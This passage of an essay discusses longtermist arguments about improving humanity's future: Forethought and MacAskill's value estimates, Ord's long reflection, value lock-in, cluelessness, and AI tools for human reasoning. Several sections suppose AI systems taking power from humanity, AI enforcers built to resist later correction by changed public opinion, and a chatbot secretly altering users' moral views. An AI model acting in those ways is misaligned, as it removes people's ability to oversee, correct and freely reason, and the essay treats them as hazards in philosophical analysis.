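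The result depends on multiplying the factors together. If they were added instead, a future that failed completely on one of them would lose at most a fifth of the possible total. Forethought's way of measuring value is also open to dispute. By this measure, a future is less than half as good as a near-best one if people should give it up for a coin toss between the near-best future and extinction. Most people would surely refuse to stake the common-sense utopia on that coin toss. Forethought admits that its view is not intuitively obvious, but argues that most moral theories are just as demanding. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Theories that put a ceiling on the value of good things tend to be demanding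 in another way, since a tiny share of suffering can outweigh the last improvements. Readers who think morality is mainly about treating existing people well have much less reason to accept the conclusion.

William MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10% after considering how people might converge on good values or bargain with one another, and later settled on 5 to 10%. These figures are one philosopher's judgment, and nobody can verify them.

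*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses similar figures to compare removing threats to humanity's survival with improving the future if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the possible value. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the possible value. Raising the 10% to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising it to just 12.5% would add as much as removing every threat.

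But nobody knows how to do either job completely, and the comparison doesn't show how much a year's work on each would achieve. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his own view and concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

### Ord's long reflection

If people do not yet know what a near-best future would be, they have a reason to put off decisions they cannot reverse. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then enter a "Long Reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue it. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years, according to *Long reflection*.

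*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before they settle other stars. He says that for a civilisation that might last billions of years, this is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. His main reason for such a long debate is that thoughtful people have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle took ethics very seriously and still defended slavery, so people today are probably wrong about something equally important.

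In MacAskill's version, AI would supply arguments and perhaps create new experiences that bear on moral questions, but people would make the judgments. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a powerful system to find out what is right and then do it. Awakening might be one of the new experiences. People who had tried it could describe it to others, though they might be poor judges of what they had given up, as Anna is of her old ambitions.

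It is unclear who would stop an impatient group from leaving for another star 300 years into the debate. A government strong enough to stop them could also decide how the debate ended. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects to relying on wiser descendants. He argues that if careful and compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the disasters. The greater danger is that such people never get control, and planning a long debate does little to prevent that. The long reflection may also not need to be long, since AI could produce a thousand years' worth of arguments in a few months. People would still need time to digest them, as mathematicians do with AI-written proofs.

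Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a viatopia, a state from which society can find its way to a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a state might include a low risk of catastrophe, many open options, and people who are able and willing to reflect on their values. This is a more modest goal than a 10,000-year debate, and societies could approach it gradually.

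### Power first or wisdom first

Ord puts safety before reflection. But to become safe, people may have to settle who holds power before they have become any wiser.

Forethought describes how a government could then make its present values last. It could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still follow it. This would be like the US Supreme Court being able to ask James Madison what he meant whenever it disagreed about his intent. Technology that stopped ageing could keep the same leaders in office, and the designers of new minds could make citizens who sincerely agreed with them. Individuals could also lock in their own values. A man who made himself want to obey his religious teacher, and want to keep that desire, would have no reason to remove either desire.

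None of this has to work perfectly at the start. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Ten such periods would cover more than 10,000 years, about as long as MacAskill's imagined debate. But if each period had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be about 35%.

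Suppose that in 2040 the major powers sign a permanent treaty that gives companies full ownership of any digital minds they create, and AI systems enforce it. By 2060, reflection and better science have convinced nearly everyone that many of these minds suffer. People have become wiser, but too late to change the treaty, because the signatories designed the AI systems to keep enforcing it even if opinions changed.

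Suppose the powers postpone the treaty until people are wiser, and meanwhile most people take a treatment like Anna's. By 2060 the voters are kind, calm and well informed, and they treat digital minds generously. They also care very little about romantic love, their grandparents' languages or football, and vote to use the stadiums and archives for other things. Nobody has forced them, and hardly anyone is left who minds. Yet the people of 2040 have lost much of what they cared about, and might have refused the treatment if they had foreseen this.

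Agreeing on some things early also has a practical benefit. Someone who has never been secure might give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a safe, comfortable life, but once she is rich and safe, she may want the galaxies as well. Forethought therefore suggests that a bargain between groups with different values could satisfy more of those groups if they made it before becoming extremely wealthy.

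The two dangers call for different precautions, but people could combine them. They could settle some protections early, such as a ban on torturing any mind, and leave questions about humanity's ultimate aims open. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open, so the treaty of 2040 might expire after ten years unless the parties renewed it. People could also delay irreversible treatments until volunteers had tried reversible ones for several years. But ten years may be long enough for leaders to entrench themselves, and voters whose minds have changed will also decide which protections to renew.

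### Whether the future should stay recognisably human

In one hypothetical future, a few centuries from now, most people have joined into large minds that feel constant joy, understand physics completely and never quarrel. They have no families and make no jokes. Some people would regard this as the end of humanity, and others as its greatest success.

People who want a recognisably human future care about particular things, not simply whatever wiser beings would choose. A woman who loves her village chapel will not feel consoled if someone replaces it with a finer building that every later visitor prefers. Similarly, someone who loves human beings may want them to continue even if something more valuable could take their place. They can also argue from caution, since we know from the inside what makes a human life go well, but would have to rely on a very different mind's own reports to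 judge how well its life was going. Researchers already struggle to interpret such reports from meditators, who have ordinary human brains.

People who welcome radical change reply that every earlier generation could have said the same. If Aristotle's contemporaries had been able to preserve their way of life forever, they would have preserved slavery with it. Human experience may also be a small part of what is possible. Dostoevsky said that the few seconds of bliss he felt during his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Forethought suspects he was exaggerating, but adds that very different brains might support far better experiences than his did. On this view, we should be like good parents, who want their children to flourish even in ways they don't understand, and it would be selfish to prevent such lives just because we could not share them.

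Both sides have a point, because people can lose something irreplaceable in a change that is an improvement overall. A compromise might let some communities remain as they are while others transform themselves. The universe is large enough for this, but living side by side could be difficult. If every other lawyer at Anna's firm took a drug that ended tiredness, she would lose her clients unless she took it too, even if nobody forced her. People who want to remain human would therefore need protection from competition as well as from coercion. The compromise would also not satisfy a father who thinks his descendants should remain human wherever they live.

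### If AI takes control

Many people who worry about AI think it is too early to give this prospect serious attention. They argue that if AI systems take power from humanity, it will make little difference whether humans have become wise, so researchers should work on control and leave enlightenment for later.

The force of this objection depends on the odds. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving, and survivors can be expected to achieve half of the possible value, MacAskill's comparison is reversed. Removing the threats would then add 35% of the possible value (0.7 × 0.5), while perfecting the future would add only 15% (0.3 × 0.5).

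Forethought replies that preferring human control to AI control already involves a judgment about values. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who objects to this for the sake of the long-term future must think that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours. Forethought extends the point to extinction, because it thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not evolve and rebuild civilisation.

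But most people have a simpler reason to prevent a takeover, which is that they and their families do not want to die. This reason doesn't depend on a theory about what happens in other galaxies, and it justifies putting most, but not all, of the effort into control. MacAskill argues that people who care about the long-term future have neglected its quality, so a few more researchers could make a larger difference there. Some questions also can't wait for a solution to the control problem, because hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots for advice.

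### Forecasts and the history of changing values

Another complaint is that nobody can test forecasts about the values of people in the year 3000. This is true, and it is a good reason to distrust precise figures such as 5 to 10%. The complaint applies less to the premises about minds, which researchers could test within a few years by giving people AI assistants with different leanings. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, suggests also testing forecasting methods, using fields where discoveries have often overturned earlier conclusions, to see which methods hold up best. Until someone does this, it makes sense to favour work that would be useful even if the forecasts were wrong, such as developing an honest AI adviser.

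What we do now could have a lasting effect on values, though historians might object that values have always changed and will go on changing. They have changed partly because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, new inventions upset old arrangements and rival states invade. Advanced technology could weaken all of these causes. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. It guesses that about a third of the uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

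The roulette wheel analogy shows that past changes in values don't guarantee future ones, but it gives no reason to think values will settle soon. Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. In the 13th century Pope Innocent III launched a crusade to destroy Catharism, a Christian sect. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. This shows that force can eliminate a set of values, but the Church that ordered the crusade has since changed many of its own. Lasting lock-in would require something new, such as AI enforcement that doesn't degrade or change its goals, which nobody has built yet.

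### The argument from unawareness

A deeper objection is that nobody can tell whether making people wiser would improve the long-term future. DiGiovanni addresses impartial altruists, who want to benefit everyone equally, wherever and whenever they live. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, they need a reason to expect its total consequences to be better. DiGiovanni argues that we understand these consequences so poorly, and have failed to imagine so many of them, that any ranking depends on arbitrary guesses. If so, impartial altruists have no justified preference between any two actions.

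Suppose a charity can either fund an AI system that helps people reflect on their values or do nothing. Reflective voters might choose leaders who avoid wars. But reflective people might also be reluctant to seek power, and leave it to people who never doubt themselves. Or they might decide to spread life to other planets, including animals that suffer. Depending on how the charity fills the gaps in its knowledge, the project's value could be anything from −50 to +80, compared with 0 for doing nothing, and the charity has no good reason to prefer one figure to another. DiGiovanni would say that the project is then neither better than doing nothing, nor worse, nor equal to it. If the two were equal, a small extra benefit would make the project better. But an extra benefit of 1 only changes the range to −49 to +81, so the project would still be neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

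DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad on balance is different from knowing that they balance. We also have little evidence that our hunches about the whole future of the universe are even slightly better than chance, though our hunches about next year's elections may be. People who try to improve that future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad.

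*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear how poor our understanding must be before we should stop trusting our best guess. If pressing a button were guaranteed to have catastrophic consequences overall, anyone would be justified in thinking it better not to press it. The example is artificial, but it shows that ignorance comes in degrees. Someone would have to argue separately that we know too little about wisdom to trust our best guess about it.

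DiGiovanni's argument seriously challenges confident claims that wiser people would make the universe better. But it does not favour the rival projects, because it also applies to work on AI control, and even to doing nothing, when these are justified by their effects on the distant future. DiGiovanni also accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. We can object to a chatbot secretly changing people's moral views, or ask whether Anna's treatment will make her indifferent to her clients, without knowing how the distant future will go. The argument therefore weakens reasons that concern living people much less than those that depend on lock-in.

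### Projects on AI for human reasoning

A small field now tries to use AI to help people think better. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to work on pilot projects for 12 weeks between July and October 2025. The Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists several tools with similar aims. Hydrangea labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources, Mirai challenges users' assumptions in an AI version of their own voice, and Norma shows the moral values behind political claims.

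Most of these tools deal with facts and decisions. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk by the research-software company's chief executive, describes others. One, called Decision Mate, would talk to each member of a group separately and help them find a decision they could all accept. The talk also proposes testing AI models themselves, for instance on whether events a model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and whether ChatGPT favors OpenAI over its competitors.

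The talk reports one concrete success, the first AI-written note to pass the selection process on the social network X. Users of X can write notes that add context to posts, and the site takes account of disagreement among users when it chooses notes. AI could therefore supply notes for far more posts than volunteers can, but this does not show that people who read the notes reason any better. The experiments on conspiracy theories are better evidence, because they measured what people believed two months later. A comparable test of Norma would check whether its users could describe their opponents' values more accurately and understood their own any better.

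Elicit's chief executive thinks getting people to use such tools may matter more than building them. He describes a common expectation that superintelligence will arrive perhaps six to twelve months after AI begins to greatly speed up AI research. A tool that nobody has adopted by then would probably come too late to help with the most important decisions.
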